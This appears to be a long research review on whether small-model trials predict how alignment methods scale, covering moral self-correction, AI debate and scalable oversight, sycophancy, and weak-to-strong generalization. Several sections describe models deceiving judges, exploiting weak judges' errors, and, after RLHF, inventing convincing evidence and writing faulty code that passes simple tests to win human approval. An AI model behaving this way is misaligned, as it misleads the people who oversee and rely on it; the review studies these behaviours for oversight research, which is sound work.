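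A pronoun test gives better evidence. Ganguli and colleagues had models fill in the missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a nurse whose shift was ending. They then measured the correlation between how likely a model was to choose a female pronoun for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. Without any request, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so all the models had equal room to change. Asking the models to avoid bias lowered it only at 22B parameters and above. When asked to think first, the 175B model's correlation fell to around zero. The same model could also match the real employment figures almost perfectly when asked to, so it was following the instruction and hadn't just become less inclined to use gendered pronouns.

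Their third test shows how much behaviour can vary at a single model size. A law professor asks whether to admit a student, and the researchers change only the student's race. They gave the 175B model the same instruction to ignore race at different stages of RLHF training. After 50 steps, it was 15 points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. After 1,000 steps, it was 10 points more likely.

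### The same request to newer small models

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) repeated the pronoun test and parts of BBQ on models from 355M to 70B parameters. Asking for unbiased answers helped every model of 3.8B or more but made a 1B model worse. Two versions of GPT-2, at 355M and 774M, couldn't answer in the required format.

The 3.8B model was Microsoft's Phi-3. On BBQ it did better than the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, both with the request and without it. In the pronoun test, the request helped Phi-3, whereas it had made no difference to the 3.5B, 6.4B and 13B models of Ganguli and colleagues. The two studies scored the tests differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Liu and colleagues counted a pronoun as fair only if the model chose "they" or a related word. They scored BBQ by how often the model gave the right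 answer, so a small model with no particular bias still has wrong answers to correct.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out which ability the smallest models lacked. They wrote three versions of the request for the pronoun test, from a vague one that asked for an answer without gender stereotyping to a specific one that told the model to use "they". All the models from 3.8B up got perfect scores with the most specific version, but the smaller ones still failed. That version gives away the answer, so the smaller models couldn't reliably follow a simple instruction, whether or not they understood stereotypes. An early trial such as the one with RoBERTa-large may have failed for the same reason, in which case its result isn't evidence about whether ethical advice is useful.

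Liu and colleagues attribute Phi-3's success mainly to its safety training. That is plausible, but the models also differed in developer, design and pretraining. The 3.8B threshold also depends partly on which models they chose, since they tested none between 1B and 3.8B. The smaller models were older or had less training in following instructions, so better training might lower the threshold.

Success on these tests may not require much understanding. When Liu and colleagues asked for biased answers instead, the 7B and 70B Llama models complied on every test. Asking models to explain first how to avoid bias helped only the 70B model consistently. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examined models' behaviour and internal states and concluded that models aren't morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.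 If so, newer small models may have learned to give answers that score well on such tests, and might still fail at criticism that requires finding an unfamiliar fault. Neither the Phi-3 result nor the 8B version of Constitutional AI tests that harder task.

### Parameter count and ability

If parameter count were a good measure of the ability to use language feedback, related methods should start working at similar sizes. They don't.

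| Method | Largest model that didn't benefit | Smallest model that did |
|---|---|---|
| Following written feedback (Scheurer and colleagues) | 1.3B | 6.7B, with 8.7% success |
| Instruction tuning (Wei and colleagues) | 8B | 68B |
| Avoiding gendered pronouns on request (Ganguli and colleagues) | 13B | 22B |
| Avoiding bias on request (Liu and colleagues) | 1B | 3.8B |

Some of the variation comes from task difficulty, and some from the model sizes each team had. But the last two rows cover much the same task, and the smallest successful model went from 22B to 3.8B in under two years. A statement such as "self-correction emerges at 22B" describes one family of models with one kind of training.

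Size is a much better guide within a model family. The larger GPT-3 models followed feedback more often, and Ganguli and colleagues trained all the models in their experiments on the same human feedback data. Extra training doesn't always make up for smaller size. InstructGPT was trained much more on instructions than GPT-3, but at 6.7B parameters it removed the offensive words less often (5.4% against 8.7%), and at 175B the two did about equally well.

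Saunders and colleagues ranked their five models by how well each predicted human-written examples after fine-tuning, rather than by parameter count, because the models had different pretraining data. This measure reflects training quality as well as size, but it averages over many skills, so a model could score well and still be poor at criticism. The offensive-word test measures the required ability more directly and needs no human labels. A researcher using it would have learned that a 1.3B model couldn't follow feedback before paying people to write any.

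## Does debate help judges more when the debaters are stronger?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for very capable AI systems, so the most important question is how judges fare as debaters improve. Stronger debaters are better both at defending false answers and at exposing them. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues assumed, extra ability should help the honest side more, and judges should become more accurate as both debaters get stronger.

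Their digit experiment compared pixels chosen in debate with random pixels, not strong debaters with weak ones, so it didn't test this prediction. It also made lying hard, because debaters could name the wrong digit but could only reveal pixels that were really in the picture. Debaters who use language can invent facts, quote selectively or overwhelm the judge with detail.

### Human debaters

Parrish and colleagues twice found no evidence that debate helped judges. Their debaters were experienced human writers, so weak AI debaters can't explain the results.

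The later success of Michael and colleagues, with 84% accuracy in debate against 74% in consultancy, rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Nineteen people, including twelve from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software confirmed were in the story. Judges chose when to stop, and their score was

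S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. A judge who is 80% sure of the right answer after two extensions scores −0.42, while one who calls it even at the outset scores −1.

Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. They were usually right after a debate, but they scored only slightly better than someone who refused to guess, because confident mistakes lower the score heavily. A judge who gives the right answer a 5% chance scores below −4.

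Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues didn't. Their debates could always go on for another round, so any false claim might still be challenged. Their judges couldn't skim the story and ignore the arguments. Their judges could also question the debaters. All three reasons concern the debate format, so the early null results are weak evidence about whether debate needs large models.

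The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The calculation treats the sessions as independent, but some shared a story and the same people took part repeatedly. The researchers also introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

When GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced the human debaters and consultants in the same experiment, human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. If we count skilled people as stronger than GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy grew with strength, from −2 percentage points to +10. Half of that change came from lower accuracy in consultancy, and half came from a rise in debate accuracy from 78% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant.

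Consultancy got worse with human consultants because they were better liars than GPT-4, deceiving the judge 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore grow even if debate helps judges no more than before. To learn whether stronger debaters help judges, we have to measure the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy in debate itself.

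### Rating a debater's skill

Researchers usually measure strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted share of debates that the first one wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

This is the reward-model formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of debaters argues a question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then choose the ratings that best fit the results. They can do this without knowing the right answers, which is useful because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check.

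Where the right answers are known, each debater can have two more ratings, E_C for when it argues for the correct answer and E_I for when it argues for the incorrect one. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings, not their level, so making debaters more persuasive does not necessarily make the judge more accurate. In the invented example below, three improved debaters each beat the original about three times in four, but their effects on the judge differ widely.

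| Debater | E_C | E_I | Wins against the original | Judge's accuracy when it debates itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| Better at both sides equally | 250 | 150 | 74% | 64% |
| Better mainly at arguing for the truth | 300 | 100 | 73% | 76% |
| Better mainly at arguing for falsehoods | 150 | 250 | 76% | 36% |

A confident style might raise both ratings equally, but other skills could favour the liar. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI, in which people argued about tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could confidently say which step was at fault. A judge may be unable to tell such an argument from a long and valid one. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their own debates,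 where a short quotation often settled the question.

### More persuasive debaters on story questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used these ratings to test AI debaters on the same collection of stories. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Software marked which quotations appeared in the text.

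Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments using criticism from another model. The researchers created 20 debaters by giving four language models different amounts of this help. They rated the debaters in a tournament on 291 questions, then had each one debate a copy of itself on 400 others.

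The results matched the prediction from Irving and colleagues' assumption. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, this advantage grew with their overall rating, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The choice of language model affected ratings more than the extra help did. When GPT-4-Turbo debated using the best of 16 drafts, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in consultancy and 48% when they answered alone. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

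Human judges did better still, with 88% accuracy in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% without help. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear with fixed transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). The tests used 953 judgments by 21 people, but each judge saw the same batch of 47 questions, so the effective sample is smaller. The evidence for a rising trend comes mainly from the AI judges.

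Some of the trend may be due to RLHF, which developers had used on all these models. It tends to make models honest and may leave them bad at defending falsehoods. Debate might not favor the truth as much if the models had learned to deceive. Khan and colleagues also stress that the debaters needed verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

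### Training a debater

Choosing the best of several drafts puts only mild pressure on a debater to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) applied more pressure by training an 8B-parameter version of Llama 3. They first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued to the end from each. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the model's side, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely.

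Arnesen and colleagues criticized Khan and colleagues' study because its GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with the consultant is right half the time, so the 54% accuracy in consultancy partly reflected the judge's tendency to agree too readily. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments before using it as a judge. They also thought the link between skill and accuracy in the earlier data was unclear among the strongest debaters.

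After self-play, the debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. The reported p-value is below one in a million. With one debate per question and independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points, so such a small p-value presumably depends on repeated debates or paired comparisons. It also doesn't show that the gain would carry over to other kinds of question.

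The gain in accuracy was small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. Winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 270 rating points. Accuracy averaged around 77% in these debates, and at that level a rise of 4 percentage points widens the gap between E_C and E_I by only about 40 rating points. The comparison is rough, because Arnesen and colleagues decided each win by averaging the judge's confidence over two debates. Still, most of what the model learned apparently helped it argue for either answer.

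Some of what the debater learned through self-play was useful to the judge. It quoted about twice as many words from the story as it had before. A consultant trained in the same way came to repeat itself more and quote less, though the decline in quotation was barely significant. Its training did not make the judge more accurate. The debater's new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge that hadn't taken part in the training. The consultant's worked much less reliably on GPT-4o, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the original judge.

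Model size can't have caused these gains, because the debater had 8B parameters throughout. Training a debater doesn't guarantee them either. In an earlier attempt, Radhakrishnan (2023) found no significant improvement in accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two more recent attempts. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

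### Tasks with nothing hidden

In all these story experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so a stronger debater could help just by finding better quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also works without this information gap. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see a source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about pictures, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides.

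Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it beat a judge answering alone less consistently. When the source text was hidden from the judges, debate helped three of the four. Letting a judge read the source text worked better than any debate about it.

The results were different on the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped only GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence of a benefit when four judges were tested. It made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It hurt Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

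Kenton and colleagues then rated five debaters, using 512 pairings. Higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found and appeared mainly in the tasks with a hidden text. The advantage of arguing for the truth didn't clearly grow with rating. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the best of four drafts, its rating rose but the judge's accuracy didn't significantly change, much as in the invented example where the debater improved equally at both sides. These ratings came from debates with only opening arguments, so we can't tell from them whether stronger debaters are better at refuting each other.

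The four tests of debater strength fit together fairly well once we take the task into account.

| Test | What made the debaters stronger | Judge | Change in accuracy with greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people in place of GPT-4 | People | 78% to 84%, not significant |
| Khan and colleagues | Better models, choosing among drafts | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | Clear rise |
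| Arnesen and colleagues | Self-play at a fixed size | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Up 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | Better models, choosing among drafts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Small rise |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Better models, choosing among drafts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Little change |

Kenton and colleagues also tested a fairer version of consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. As the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 88% of the time on tasks with a source text and 84% of the time on text-only tasks without one, so judges could do well by trusting it. On tasks with a source text, judges were more accurate with this consultant than in a debate where one side chose its answer in the same way. But judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent attacked it. This matters if developers train a model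 on the judge's verdicts, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

### The gap between debater and judge

The gap in strength between the judge and the debaters can also grow too large. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ratings between the two systems, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

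This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on stories. A judge who knows less than the debaters can still read a quotation, but one who reasons less well may be unable to tell which argument is sound. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate even when the source text was hidden from it. A judge as capable as the debaters had little to learn from them when it could see everything they saw. For judges between these extremes, a stronger debater may help if the judge can use its arguments.

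Elasky and colleagues tried to specify when this happens. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with no information gap between the debaters and the judge. One model proposed a solution, and a copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed based on its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

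Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because judges tend to approve what they read. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, which is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each has the form

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the score on correct solutions, TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, FP is the number of incorrect solutions it approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. For the score on incorrect solutions, TP is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP and FN swap. A judge who approves everything scores 82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of 41.

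| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
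| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited from debate. Qwen3.5-35B trailed its debater by 9 points on programming and benefited, while Qwen3-4B trailed by 13 and didn't. The gap in parameter count doesn't explain it either, since gpt-oss-120B is about six times the size of its judge.

The two groups did differ in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this skill in the critic, and in the judge when it had seen only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained, and about as good as the judge in the other two.

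The judge also had to check what the critic said. Transcript reviews found that judges in the successful pairings nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. gpt-oss-20B did so between 67% and 82% of the time without a critic, but between 16% and 31% with one, when it started summarising the disagreement instead of resolving it. Qwen3-4B showed a similar decline.

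This hypothesis fits the data, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Successful judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so accepting the critic's verdict outright would have worked about as well. None of the critics was trying to mislead the judge, and a critic with a reason to lie would be a harder and more relevant test of oversight.

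### Rebuttals and questions

These later experiments also bear on the three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for their success. One was that judges benefit from questioning the debaters. If so, judges should be less accurate when they can't ask questions. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges who only read the finished transcript were just as accurate as those who could comment after every round.

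Longer debates haven't helped AI judges either. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-round debates. Elasky and colleagues found that removing all rebuttals had no measurable effect, and verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. They suggest a shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict.

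Arnesen and colleagues separated the parts of debate in more detail by adding two kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants read separately, with the judgments averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants read together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were 9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, and 7 of those points came from hearing a case for both answers. At most 2 came from the debaters responding to each other, and even those might come from how the debaters were trained, because this consultant had never practised against an opponent.

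The hidden story is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations. But the evidence against the other two is mostly about AI debaters, which may simply be bad at rebuttal. Michael and colleagues' human judges made a quarter of their errors in debate when they stopped after the first round, before either debater could reply. Human debaters may get more out of a second round than the models did.

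The original argument for debate depends on one side exposing the other's lies, so the unimportance of rebuttals is a problem for it. Current AI debates seem to help judges mainly by presenting evidence for both answers or by providing a better-informed opinion. Stronger debaters might use rebuttals more, but there is little sign of this so far.

### Human and AI judges without an information gap

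In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested human judges on questions with no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

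The study divided its 507 human participants among five conditions. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people read a debate by themselves and about 80 had a consultant. With groups that small, 57.6% isn't significantly better than guessing. The final difference between debate and consultancy is about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also began below 50%, and if that was bad luck, some improvement was likely on a second attempt.

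Pooling several people's judgments, weighted by their confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues got this result by reanalysing data from two of their conditions, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

Results with AI judges were mixed. When the judges were asked for their own opinions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest judges, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with an assigned belief that was false half the time, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but made little difference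 to the other three large models.

So the contrast between people and AI judges is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. But the smallest judge's collapse fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge must be able to use the arguments it is given. Because Opus 4.5 was the only debater, we can't tell from the study whether a stronger debater would have helped people more.

### Cooperation instead of competition

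A less adversarial procedure might do as well as AI debate if the contest itself adds little. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models looked for the source of their disagreement. After each exchange, either could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they stopped when they agreed. On three sets of expert-level questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate.

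Their analysis shows why cooperation can help a weak judge. Suppose the models begin with different answers, one of which is right, and the judge accepts any answer they both settle on. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

P(both settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q,

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. In debate, the models always disagree, so accuracy is just q. With invented numbers, if q is 50% and the models settle on the right answer 40% of the time, on the wrong one 20% of the time, and stay divided otherwise, cooperation gives 40% + 40% × 50%, or 60%.

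The judge contributes little in that example. Most of the improvement comes from the models persuading each other, and the judge accepts their mistakes along with their successes. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both procedures. Debate is meant to work even when the models can't be trusted, which this comparison didn't test. The comparison shows that making models defend fixed positions can waste some of their ability when they are trying to be helpful.

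### What greater strength has been shown to do

Stronger debaters have made judges more accurate when the debaters could show verified evidence that the judges couldn't otherwise see, though the effect ranged from clear to slight. When the judge already had all the information, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made little difference. Elasky and colleagues' most capable pairings gained from debate on such tasks, but their judges were stronger too, so we can't attribute the gain to the debaters alone.

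The evidence therefore suggests that judges' accuracy rises with debater strength if the debaters have something checkable to add and the judge is able and willing to check it. It doesn't support a general rise in accuracy. The evidence for an effect of model size is even weaker, because Khan and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' debaters differed in developer and training as well as parameters, and Arnesen and colleagues improved theirs without making it larger.

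## Do small trials underrate alignment methods more often than they overrate them?

We can't tell from the known cases, because a list of methods that did better at scale includes only methods that small trials underrated, however rare those are. To estimate a rate, we would need to follow every method researchers tried on small models, including the ones they dropped and the ones that later did worse than expected.

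Many cases in which a small trial misjudged a method go unrecorded. Researchers rarely return to a method after a weak trial, so nobody learns whether it would have worked in a large model. They also seldom write up a promising method that failed when they scaled it up, whereas a success after an early failure makes a good paper and people remember it.

Suppose researchers try 200 methods on small models. Half look promising and half look weak, and the trials are wrong about 20 methods in each half.

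| Invented example | Looked weak, would work at scale | Looked promising, would fail at scale |
|---|---|---|
| All such methods | 20 | 20 |
| Methods someone tests at scale | 5 | 16 |
| Methods someone also writes up | 5 | 2 |

Selection can make small trials seem to underrate methods more often than they overrate them, or the reverse, even when both errors are equally common. Suppose they are equally common, and researchers drop 20 good methods after small trials. If they later retry five of those, the published results might show five underrated methods and two overrated ones. If they had retried only one, the results would show one underrated method and two overrated ones. We don't know the real rates.

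Chance also affects retests. If ten methods each truly add 2 points, and each is tested in a trial with a standard error of 3 points, the best-looking method will on average seem to add about 6.6 points and the worst-looking will seem to subtract about 2.6. If researchers repeat both trials, the first result will probably be lower and the second higher, even at the same model size.

Experiments that test one method at several sizes avoid some of these problems, because researchers usually report every size they tested. Several of these experiments suggest that small trials can overrate a method.

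### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a 2022 test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or language research. According to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), sycophancy rose with model size up to 52B parameters, and RLHF didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it.

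Wei, Huang and colleagues found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8B to 62B parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning increased it at every size, by 26.0% on average in the 8B model. Larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's views. If so, a small model looks independent only because it can't do this well, and a small trial will underestimate how sycophantic the large model will be. But sycophancy also rose with size in the untuned models, so the trend doesn't show that tuning does more harm in larger models.

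The same study also tested a remedy, which one test on the small model underrated. The researchers fine-tuned models on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's opinion, leaving out claims that the model couldn't judge correctly on its own. They then gave the models prompts in which a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The larger models learned to reject almost all of these sums, but the 8B model began to accept all of them. But on the opinion questions, the remedy reduced sycophancy by 8.8% in the 8B model and by 4.7% in one of the 62B models. A researcher with only the 8B model could have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

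Later work attributes less of models' agreement with users to preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of their training. The table shows how often, in percent, the models agreed with the user on the questions from Perez and colleagues.

| Model | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final version |
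|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

In two of the models, most of the rise came before preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest rise came afterwards, when its developers used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Across three sycophancy tests, preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. These models have at most 8B parameters, and their developers used preference methods that need no separate reward model, so the results may not hold for RLHF on models with 52B parameters.

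Sycophancy about facts follows a different pattern. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave 56 models, from 0.3B to 32B parameters, questions they could answer correctly, then added pressure towards a wrong answer. An argument from an expert changed the answer 55% of the time, compared with 17% for a user who was very unsure. They also compared 23 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. In 17 pairs, the tuned version resisted its most damaging kind of pressure better. Five of the six exceptions had 4B parameters or fewer.

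A small trial of instruction tuning could therefore wrongly suggest that it makes large models easier to talk out of the truth. Other findings on model size conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 17 models in which larger ones resisted pressure better over several turns of conversation. De Marez and colleagues cite a study in which explanations for an answer swayed larger Llama 2 models more easily than smaller ones. Whether small trials underrate or overrate a method seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy and pressure involved.

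### Approval without correctness

A trial can also overrate a method at any model size if it measures the wrong thing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7B models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

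| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write faulty programs that passed the few tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

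These results cast some doubt on the successes of RLHF in larger models, since Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues relied heavily on labellers' preferences. The doubt is smaller where people can check the work easily, and a short summary of a Reddit post is easier to check than an answer about a passage of 5,000 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labellers carefully. Wen and colleagues tested only one model size, so we can't tell whether larger models mislead people more. Their programming reward also imitated how people check programs, although real people did the final evaluation.

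### Weak supervisors and strong students

If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, even today's largest RLHF experiments may turn out to have been too easy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using small models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. Their measure of success was

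performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score),

where the ceiling is the large model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 62 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over 50% for the largest. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of it, so a trial with a small student would have overestimated how well the method works with larger ones. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This task was the closest to alignment work, and a researcher who had tested only the language tasks would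 have badly overrated the method.

Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass humans. They improved the reward-model results by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This recovered roughly another 10 to 20% of the gap. They reached 30 to 40% only by also stopping training at the best moment, which they identified using correct labels that a real supervisor wouldn't have.

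One improvement would have looked useless in a small trial. It rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. On the language tasks, this made small students slightly worse, but it raised the largest student's recovery under the weakest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students generally copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which may be why encouraging them to disagree worked.

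Later theoretical work suggests that a stronger student can't fully make up for a poor supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels, which is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that stopping early helped.

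### Sudden jumps and pass-or-fail scores

Some small trials may look like complete failures because of how researchers score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abilities improve steadily as models grow, and that pass-or-fail scores make the improvement look sudden.

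If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

The approximation assumes that errors are independent. With invented values of p and answers of ten tokens, steady progress looks like this:

| Model | Each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
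| Large | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Suppose that an alignment method raises p by 5 percentage points at every size. The small model's accuracy goes from 0.10% to 0.25%, and the large model's from 34.9% to 59.9%. On a test with 200 questions, the small model would still have about a 60% chance of getting every answer wrong, so the researcher would probably see no benefit. If the researcher counted wrong tokens instead, both models would average half a token fewer per answer.

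The choice of score still depends on what one thinks matters. The method halves the large model's rate of wrong tokens, from 10% to 5%, but cuts the small model's rate by only a tenth. A user who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a wrong sum with fewer wrong digits. Pass-or-fail accuracy may be the right measure of a finished product but a poor way to tell whether a method has started to work.

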